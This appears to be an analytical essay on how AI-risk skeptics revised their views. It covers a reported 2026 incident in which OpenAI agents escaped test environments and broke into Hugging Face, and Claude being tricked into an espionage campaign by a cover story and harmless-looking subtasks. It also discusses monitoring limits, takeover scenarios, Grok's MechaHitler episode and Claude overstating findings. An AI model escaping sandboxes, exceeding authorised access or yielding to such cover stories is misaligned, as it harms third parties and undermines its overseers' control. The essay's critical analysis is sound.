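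The evidence for negligence is strong. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's models had repeatedly escaped test environments over the previous months. He adds that the agents weren't trying hard to hide from OpenAI, which didn't look. People outside the company also knew of the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from spring 2025 in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises had shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

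OpenAI wasn't the only careless company. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, notes that Anthropic checked its own tests after the news and found three cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' data. He compares the break-in to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is useful because a virus can escape without malice and still be dangerous.

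Some people suspected a marketing stunt. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story". He saw it as part of a campaign that OpenAI began in 2019, when it called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. By calling the technology dangerous, he said, the company also implies that it is powerful and worth investing in. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus also cited a software engineer who thought OpenAI's report read like marketing, but Marcus himself took the break-in seriously.

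Thickstun was describing how OpenAI told the story, and he didn't deny that the attack had happened. A company may try to profit from an embarrassing accident it didn't stage, but marketing is a weak explanation of the whole affair. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before anyone knew OpenAI was responsible, and the later details made OpenAI look incompetent. Nguyen and colleagues report that by November 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries.

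Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that three months of reporting had replaced a story about hacking with one about agents that nobody had properly restricted. The two stories are compatible, because the missing restrictions explain how the agents got out, and the agents still broke into another company's systems after that.

### Can an accident be both normal and easily preventable?

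*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, offers the reading closest in spirit to Narayanan and Kapoor's title. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm of November 1988, a graduate student's experiment that copied itself out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. A loose network of researchers improvised a way to stop it. The scare led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider system of such teams took more than 15 years. On this view, society should welcome an accident that reveals a weakness with little harm, and should prepare to respond to the next one before restricting experiments.

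The history is good evidence that institutions can learn from a computing accident. It is less reassuring about how quickly they learn, and the Foundation for American Innovation itself warns that there won't be two decades to learn this time.

The term "normal accident" is more awkward. It comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems are so complex that accidents will happen even under flawless management. OpenAI's management was far from flawless. If Khlaaf is right that basic practices would have prevented the break-in, it wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense. If it was one, controlling AI agents is much harder than Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that Perrow also thought society might need to redesign or abandon technologies with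 this problem.

Negligence is the better explanation of this case, since OpenAI hadn't taken obvious precautions. This explanation is compatible with the claim that AI can technically be controlled, but not with the claim that companies can be relied on to control it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan published their own response on 14 September 2026. They place themselves between security experts, who blame OpenAI for skipping basic precautions, and AI safety researchers, who see an alignment crisis. They think that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But they write that control is "not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

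A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had said that control didn't seem particularly hard. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2025 essay had predicted steady innovation in control methods, and a problem can be unsolved without needing a scientific breakthrough. Their tone has still changed a lot. They now ask for new research into controlling capable agents, tools that make existing methods usable, and organisational changes so that companies adopt them.

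They also admit to specific mistakes. They were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model.

That last admission weakens the original argument most. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risk lay in deployment, so tests could catch a bad system first. In July 2026 the test itself caused the harm, before one of the models was available to the public. One expert told CBS News in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, "What happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." A model with a dangerous ability is a hazard as soon as a developer runs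 it with a way to reach the outside world, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in companies was just as important. They had expected owners to shut down and redesign a system that broke the rules in minor work. If Mowshowitz is right about the earlier escapes, OpenAI had such warnings and carried on testing, which means that safeguard could fail even if no AI deceived anyone.

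In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. In their 2026 response, they treat the errors as partial. That seems reasonable for the economic half of their thesis, which hardly depends on how OpenAI runs its tests. It's harder to accept for safety, where much of their argument depended on how companies behave.

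### A warning shot, or an early failure that people caught?

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, takes a much darker view of the break-in. He co-invented a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. He argues that the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that they didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

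A takeover differs from a burglary mostly in those two missing elements, and the case provides little evidence that they are coming. It is evidence that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack without human direction if they had a reason to. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that before July 2026, but it would be difficult to do so now.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They had predicted that dangerous behavior would appear in weak and visible forms before it could do serious harm. They think the break-in supports this prediction, because the agents became notorious while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing a disaster. They also credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure on companies. Their view is close to saying that the break-in was a warning shot and that people noticed it.

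The continuity claim survives, but with less support than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The known cases include only agents that somebody caught, and those will tend to be the clumsy ones. OpenAI discovered this attack partly by luck, when a separate group of agents set off an alarm. Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defenses, but only after the agents were inside. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of protection at the target.

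Doubts also remain about whether today's control methods can keep up. OpenAI plans to use AI models to monitor the written reasoning of other models. But Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which also investigated the attack, found that AI-written analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. That analysis involved reconstructing 70,000 messages, which is harder than raising an alarm. In July, a monitor that only had to notice that supposedly offline agents were online would have been enough.

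That does little to confirm or refute the AI Futures Project's objection. The break-in did cast some doubt on one assumption of ordinary security, that defenders know which programs are on their side, because the intruders were OpenAI's own models. But nobody has yet seen what happens when a highly capable agent faces a company that has taken every known precaution. OpenAI's failure can't show that such precautions would be too weak. Even if they would have worked in July 2026, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, that is little evidence that they would stop the agents of 2030.

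## Why did LeCun and others discount AI-run cyberattacks?

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds partly because AI became good at hacking faster than they expected. Yann LeCun had less reason to reconsider, because he doesn't think language models are the sort of AI that could threaten humanity. But AI's skill at hacking was still awkward for him, since hacking takes planning and skill with software tools, and he had said that language models were bad at both.

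### Why chatbot failures don't make LeCun fear extinction

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, argues that language models have no common sense or memory and can't plan their answers. To show how little a model can learn from text, he compares one with a four-year-old. The model learned from about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that 2 million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry about 10 bytes a second:

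16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much data as the model had. The calculation is correct but doesn't prove much, because bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what the child saw a moment earlier, and children born blind also grow up to reason and plan.

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said that it would be many years before machines outsmarted people, and that such a machine would still run in a data center with an off switch (Fortune, 2023). "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he added. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that by 2025 he thought human-level AI might arrive within five to ten years, though probably with a different design from today's language models. He compared making it safe to making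 airplanes safe.

The design he has in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI, has a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. Before acting, the machine would consider many possible sequences of actions, predict the results of each, and choose the sequence with the lowest cost:

total cost = distance of the final state from the goal + guardrail costs of every state along the way

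A guardrail is a permanent rule that penalizes any action the machine predicts would be dangerous. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts toward a baby. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. The Decoder reports that his examples of guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

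LeCun calls this "safe by construction", but it's only as safe as the machine's predictions are accurate. A robot that fails to predict that a child will run into the room will assign no penalty to swinging its arm. LeCun's own slides list preventing bad plans by machines with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. The penalties are also hard to set. If a guardrail's penalty is moderate, an important enough task can outweigh it, and if the penalty is enormous, the robot may never move near people. These problems don't show that the design is worse than a chatbot, which has no such guardrails, but nobody has yet built a system that is safe by construction.

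On these premises, no chatbot failure is evidence about extinction. When a language model invents a court case or praises Hitler, LeCun can blame the design. He had already written in his 2024 slides that language models "are not controllable". When a model does something impressive, he can say that it still has no world model, so it can't plan a takeover. A future machine with a world model would have guardrails, so a chatbot's misbehavior would be weak evidence of how that machine would behave. He thinks such failures are about equally likely whether or not advanced AI will be dangerous.

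This leaves out systems that can't take over the world but can do serious damage. The TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun in January 2024 and says he is agnostic about existential risk, objected that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous.

LeCun has never denied that people will misuse AI. In his Senate testimony of September 2023 (Hendrix's *Transcript*, 2023), he said that people would use it "for good and bad ends". In the 2024 slides, he answered the worry about bad people with powerful AI by saying that the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down their evil AI. He also wrote in them that language models are not good at reasoning, planning or using tools such as search engines and databases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had misused a language model, which had apparently done all of these things well enough to be useful to them.

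### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to common security tools such as network scanners and password crackers.

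Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers told it they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. After a person chose a target, Claude mapped the target's network, found a weakness, and wrote code to exploit it. It then paused for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords and tried them on other systems. It sorted the data it found by its value to spies, and a person decided which data to take.

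Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and its public summary says that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the total time was therefore between 1 and 14 percent, close to the 10 to 20 percent of the work that Anthropic's estimate leaves for people. But time is a poor measure of who was in charge, since the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack. An ordinary network scanner also does almost all the work of scanning a network, yet it is not usually called autonomous.

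Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack, and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anyone can download and run an open model, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude on computers it controls. LeCun's claim about the evidence could be true even if his claim about the motive was false, and vice versa.

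### Was the evidence dubious?

Security researchers had good reason to complain that Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include these so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without them, nobody could use the report to find out whether they were also victims. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, made the same criticism, and Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

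A reader of Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) offered a partial defence of Anthropic, arguing that there may have been little distinctive malware to describe because the attackers mostly used open-source tools. That doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the addresses, the dates and the names of the tools. A day after publishing its summary, the company also had to correct its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The Stack reported that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had retreated from a claim about Claude's skill at finding software flaws, after an outside researcher showed that Claude had apparently invented both a flaw and its fix.

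The researchers were less convincing when they argued from what AI could do. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, several of them said that AI agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old tools. But Anthropic hadn't claimed that Claude worked without human input. The low success rate also proves less than it seems to. If "a handful" means four, the attackers succeeded about 13 percent of the time, which could easily be enough for a spy agency.

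Fabrication is also less of a problem in hacking than in law. Mata's lawyers could have caught ChatGPT's errors only by looking up the cases, which they didn't do. A hacker can check whether a stolen password works by trying it. If the login fails, the attacker or the agent itself can try something else, so errors don't simply accumulate as they do in LeCun's formula.

Reports from other companies confirm that state-linked hackers were using AI, though not that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work for the group in Anthropic's report. In October 2025, a month before that report, the security company Volexity published an account, with technical indicators, of a group it believed was linked to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, partly because the group ran so many different campaigns so quickly and made nonsensical decisions. OpenAI reported the same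 month that attackers had used its models to write basic malware. In November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that a commenter quoted on Schneier's blog, Google found that hackers linked to the Russian government had used an AI model to generate instructions for malware during attacks on Ukraine.

In *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Live Science asked academics about that figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found 90 percent hard to believe and thought existing automation could have saved as much labor. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated, and was still concerned because such tools let less skilled groups spy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but found it worrying that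 an AI had largely coordinated them.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, which soon ended doubts about whether agents could carry out such an attack at all. The attack used newer models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign was accurate. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, covering dozens of groups, but the company has a stake in those findings too.

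LeCun was right that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its most striking number. If he also meant that the danger was imaginary, the evidence already contradicted him in November 2025 and has become stronger since. Murray reached a more careful conclusion at the time. He shared most of the doubts about the report but thought AI-enabled attacks were "here to stay" and that it would be foolish to assume they would remain as clumsy.

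### Was the motive regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture would work here through the cost of compliance. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety tests, but a start-up or a volunteer project that gives its model away may have to stop. A company that expects to comply easily could therefore profit from strict rules, and frightening reports could help it get them.

LeCun had been making this charge for years. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that rivals wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy*. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* reports that he named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In lecture slides from March 2024, he warned that open-source AI must not be "regulated out of existence", a fear he later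 repeated to Murphy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, also from March 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October 2025, a month before the espionage report, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that his company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks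 was still repeating the accusation in August 2026 (Fortune 2026).

LeCun and Sacks both made the charge before Anthropic published its report on the espionage campaign, so the report can't be what convinced them. It doesn't confirm the charge either, because a company sincerely worried about hackers would have published a similar report, as would one that wanted to shut out competitors. Anthropic also had an ordinary commercial reason to publish, since it argued in the report that the abilities Claude showed in the attack make it crucial for defence. But by publishing, Anthropic also revealed that Chinese spies had tricked its flagship product with a cover story.

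LeCun's claim about Murphy is easier to check, and it doesn't hold up well. In June 2025, five months before Anthropic's report, Murphy accused leading AI companies of perpetrating a "fraud" on the American people and dismissed their talk of ethical AI as whitewash, according to Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*. He already wanted more regulation and plainly distrusted the companies, so the report gave him a new argument for a view he already held.

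LeCun had commercial interests too. When he answered Murphy, he still worked for Meta, which had released its Llama models openly and stood to lose from limits on open models. Gizmodo pointed out in 2023 that Meta could also avoid regulation by having its chief scientist tell everyone that AI wasn't very impressive. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he has since founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that has raised €1 billion. Rejecting claims about AI solely because of commercial interests would mean rejecting LeCun's as well as Anthropic's.

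The same article contains some evidence that he is sincere. In June 2026 he criticized the United States for blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, and compared the block to a ban on the printing press, even though he had spent years attacking Anthropic.

Still, LeCun's accusation doesn't address how to stop attackers who use open models. Anthropic could detect the attackers and ban their accounts because Claude runs on its computers. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had run an open model on their own machines. LeCun could reply that Anthropic's control hadn't stopped the break-ins and that defenders need open models too. Both points are reasonable and would have answered Murphy better than a theory about Anthropic's motives.

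### Was the alarm about Mythos overblown?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that almost every device uses to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code millions of times without detecting the flaw.

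On 9 April, LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", NewsX reports. He was replying to Aisle, an AI security company. Aisle had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis in Anthropic's announcement, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*.

Aisle's claim, if true, is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it gives little reason to worry less. If cheap models can find the same flaws, far more people can find them, and Anthropic can't protect anyone by restricting access to one model. That supports LeCun's view that restricting access to AI is futile, but it also means the danger is more widespread.

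Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. AllMind AI's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, a market-news summary, lists him among critics who thought the reaction was overstated and Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models. The computer scientist Cal Newport also questioned the alarm in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, after the columnist Thomas Friedman warned New York Times readers about the model. But an incremental improvement can matter a great deal if attacks that used to fail begin to work. Anthropic reported that its previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it found in Firefox into working attacks 1 percent of the time, while Mythos did so 72 percent of the time.

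Sayash Kapoor's argument applies even if Mythos is powerful. He argues that tools for finding bugs have historically helped defenders more than attackers. A software company can run such a tool on its own code before releasing a product, and one fix protects every customer. An attacker with the same tool then finds only what the company missed. Writing about the espionage campaign, DeepLearning.AI similarly argued that AI shifts the balance toward defenders because it makes flaws easier to patch.

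This argument works best for new software from a careful company. It works less well for old software that customers are slow to update, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In a made-up example, a hospital takes 60 days to install a fix, and attackers need 30 days to turn the published fix into a working attack, which leaves them 30 days to use it. If AI cuts their work to one day, they have 59 days. AI therefore mostly helps those who can repair flaws if it only finds them, but it puts slow defenders at greater risk if it can also write the attack.

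Daniel Card unintentionally described this problem when he responded to the espionage report by complaining that most organisations can't even patch the servers they know about, and that attackers still wreck them with simple scripts. He meant that AI adds little to the danger, which is good reasoning about the present marginal risk. But an organisation that doesn't install today's fixes won't benefit much when AI finds thousands more.

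The case for dismissing the capability also weakened when Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a whole corporate network, a task that Anthropic said would take a human expert days. The simulation can't show whether a well-defended company would have stopped the attack. Kapoor can accept the result because his argument doesn't require AI to be bad at hacking, but the result is much harder to reconcile with LeCun's word "self-delusion".

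### What has LeCun changed his mind about?

LeCun has adjusted his view of what language models can do, but not of the danger. In 2024 he recommended them for first drafts and help with code. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, he called them useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisted that they offer no path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he also allows that some newer systems reason by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models.

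That distinction may be scientifically useful, but it matters little to a company whose network an agent has broken into, and it makes his prediction harder to test. If a language model with tools and a way to check its work doesn't count as a language model, its successes don't refute what he said about language models.

LeCun's reassurances have stayed the same. In *Learning Abstractions* he says that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss". In May 2026 he told Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and earlier ones (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). At VivaTech he dismissed catastrophic security scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too. Filters did make spam bearable, but it's hard to agree that anyone has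 fixed scams when a fraud that began with a message and a false identity cost Arup $25 million in 2024.

LeCun wrote in his 2024 slides that engineers will solve the alignment problem "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", meaning isolated test environments. The July 2026 break-in is a problem for this claim because OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment. LeCun could fairly answer that the agents were language models, which he had called uncontrollable two years earlier. But in 2023 he had also said that people wouldn't build a system once they realized it was unsafe, and companies kept building language models.

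## Why did Gary Marcus raise his estimate of doom in 2025?

In July 2025, Gary Marcus raised his estimate of doom to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Two months earlier, he had thought it extremely unlikely that AI would wipe out humanity. He changed his estimate because he concluded that one very powerful person, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, might build an AI system even after realizing it was unsafe. Marcus thinks about as little of language models as LeCun does, but LeCun had said that people wouldn't build a system once they realized it was unsafe.

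### What does the 3 percent refer to?

When Marcus called the existential threats overblown in a June 2023 interview with AFP, he was talking about the AI of the time and gave no probability. In the same interview, he imagined people using AI to cause chaos in the markets. The victims wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. The AI in this scenario only has to help people deceive one another, which doesn't require goals of its own or much intelligence.

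In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who thinks doom is likely. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) billed the debate as a p(doom) of about 50 percent against one of less than 1 percent. Marcus recalls arguing that a catastrophe was likely but literal extinction was "vanishingly unlikely". People live all over the planet, differ genetically and are very resourceful, so a disaster that killed many would still leave survivors. He also thought AI was unlikely to turn malicious any time soon. He worried more about malicious people, such as someone making a biological weapon at home, but he expected others to stop them before they killed everyone.

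The July figure is harder to interpret, but the most natural reading is a 3 percent chance of extinction or something close to it. Marcus calls it his p(doom), and in the debate he had used "doom" to mean extinction. He can't have meant catastrophe in general, because he already considered that likely in May. But his post ends by warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which could fall far short of extinction. He gives no timeframe for the estimate.

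Three percent is still low for this debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers discuss odds of catastrophe of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more, and Marcus noted that he was below most people in the industry. The size of the change matters more, and most of the evidence behind it came from a single week. If he started at 1 percent, he needed evidence about three times as likely if the danger was real as if it wasn't. If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1 percent, the evidence had to be about 31 times as likely.

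### Sixteen hours of MechaHitler

Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network that Musk owns, and Musk often disliked its answers. In one case, when Grok answered that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of repeating the established media.

A company can change the opinions a chatbot expresses by retraining the model, which is slow and expensive, or by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each question. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the episode, describes how xAI kept choosing the cheaper method. In February 2025, after Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to the prompt to prevent such answers, but users soon got around it. After Grok's "white genocide" answers in May,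 xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. A team was then supposed to monitor Grok around the clock.

Over the first weekend of July, xAI gave Grok new instructions. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), one told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, an xAI engineer made a mistaken change to the live code that gave Grok an old set of instructions the company had shelved. Polish users noticed the difference before anyone at xAI did.

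On Tuesday a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok drew attention to the Jewish surname, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It then called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. Users also got it to write rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest how to break into his home. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the engineer's change.

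NPR's report, written the next day, linked the behavior to the "politically incorrect" instruction. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that this line could have caused it alone and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. xAI later blamed three lines in the shelved instructions, which told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. This explanation is plausible, since a chatbot that matches the tone of neo-Nazi posts will sound like a neo-Nazi, but it is the company's own account.

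The episode is weaker evidence about Grok's general character than it appears from the screenshots. Mowshowitz points out that users were trying hard to get outrageous answers, that some posts could have contained invisible instructions, and that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally. But Marcus was mainly interested in how xAI ran its systems. He inferred from the company's explanation that a few small edits could have huge effects that nobody there had predicted, and that xAI's main method of alignment was trial and error. The failure of xAI's monitoring supports him, because the company had been through a similar scandal two months before and still took until the morning to realize that something was wrong.

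### The launch of Grok 4

The next evening xAI presented a new model, Grok 4, as planned. Musk said at the event that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had also accepted that it might not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This was the first thing that frightened Marcus. In 2014 Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, but now he seemed only mildly concerned about the outcome.

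Musk's remark at the product launch is weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis, but the way xAI released Grok 4 is more informative. Other leading companies usually have testers try to provoke dangerous behavior and publish the results in a document called a model card. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he worked for a competitor, criticized xAI at length for ignoring such conventions. Marcus concluded that the company had either skipped the checks or done them badly. Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering, and one user got it to do so for a question about pizza.

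While Marcus was drafting his post, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. The department had announced contracts of up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it hadn't singled out Musk's company, and the contract didn't put Grok in charge of any weapons. The timing alarmed Marcus because the military was a Grok customer a week after a mistaken edit had led the chatbot to praise Hitler in public.

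### How a mediocre AI could be dangerous

Marcus lists eleven conditions that could together "really screw up the planet". Nine describe a person and what that person controls, including worldwide reach, influence over what people read, leverage over governments, a taste for risk, and malice or reckless indifference toward humanity. The other two are that the AI has a great deal of power and that its owner has poor control over it. Marcus adds that the AI needn't be very smart.

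In May, Marcus had thought that extinction would require either a malicious AI, which he didn't expect soon, or malicious people, whom others could stop. His later argument adds a third possibility, a reckless owner of an AI who doesn't want to kill anyone but accepts a risk that most people would refuse, and who is too rich and well connected for others to stop easily.

The owner also can't reliably control the AI, as xAI had just shown. Yet the owner puts it almost everywhere, and Musk hopes to build tens of billions of robots, far more than there are people. This weakens the reassurance Marcus had drawn from geography. Someone who makes a biological weapon at home has to spread it, whereas the robots would already be in every country, and a faulty update like the one on 7 July could reach all of them overnight. Finally, almost no regulation would make the owner test the system first or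 stop using it.

Weapons are a second route that doesn't require the robots. Marcus quotes Tom Nichols of The Atlantic, who reports that some defense analysts wonder whether AI, which reacts faster than people, could help make nuclear decisions. Nichols considers this spectacularly dangerous because AI can mistake an error for an attack, and Marcus agrees. The occasional fabrications that are a nuisance in a law office could start a war in a nuclear command center, where leaders may have only minutes to decide.

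Marcus could therefore raise his estimate without thinking any better of language models. In the same post he wrote that Grok was far from human-level AI and "hardly smart enough" to plan an effective takeover of the world. Around the turn of the year, his *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* forecast that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027 and noted that AI agents had not become reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that outwits everyone, whereas Marcus worries about a poor AI that people trust with too much. The unreliability he has complained about for years makes such an AI more dangerous.

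This argument supports a higher chance of catastrophe much better than a higher chance of extinction. Marcus had said in May that people are too scattered and resourceful for a disaster to kill them all, and an accidental nuclear war would probably leave survivors. That objection applies to everything in the story except the robots, which are the least realistic part.

### Does the number hold up?

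Marcus gives no calculation for his 3 percent, and his list shows why that matters. Suppose his scenario comes down to five conditions: a reckless owner, poor control, enormous reach, no effective regulation, and a failure so bad that nobody survives it. With invented figures and independent conditions, the chance of all five is p⁵, where p is the chance of each one:

| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
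|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 16.8% |

Any of the table's three rows is defensible, and their results differ by a factor of about 70. The conditions also aren't independent, because a reckless owner is more likely to neglect control. The combination is therefore more likely than the table implies, but nobody knows by how much.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, is more critical of such figures. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he says that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", since they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He was not talking about Marcus, but the criticism applies to an estimate of 3 percent as much as to one of 50 percent. Marcus's figure is still useful as a record of the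 direction in which his view changed and why.

Nearly all the new evidence came from one company. Marcus says most other leading models don't show Grok's antisocial tendencies unless people work much harder to bring them out. That would be a serious objection to raising his estimate if the danger depended on how the average company behaves, but it is weaker if one careless company could do worldwide harm, which is also why the AI Futures Project watches the least cautious developers. Much of the case against Musk, including his plans for robots, his political influence and the lack of regulation, was already public when Marcus debated Shapira. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had also expressed enthusiasm for Hitler in 2016, and the company had to withdraw it less than a day after its release. The new developments in July were Musk's remark, a second failure of control in two months, and the military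 contract. Together they seem to make an increase to 3 percent defensible from 1 percent, but not from 0.1 percent.

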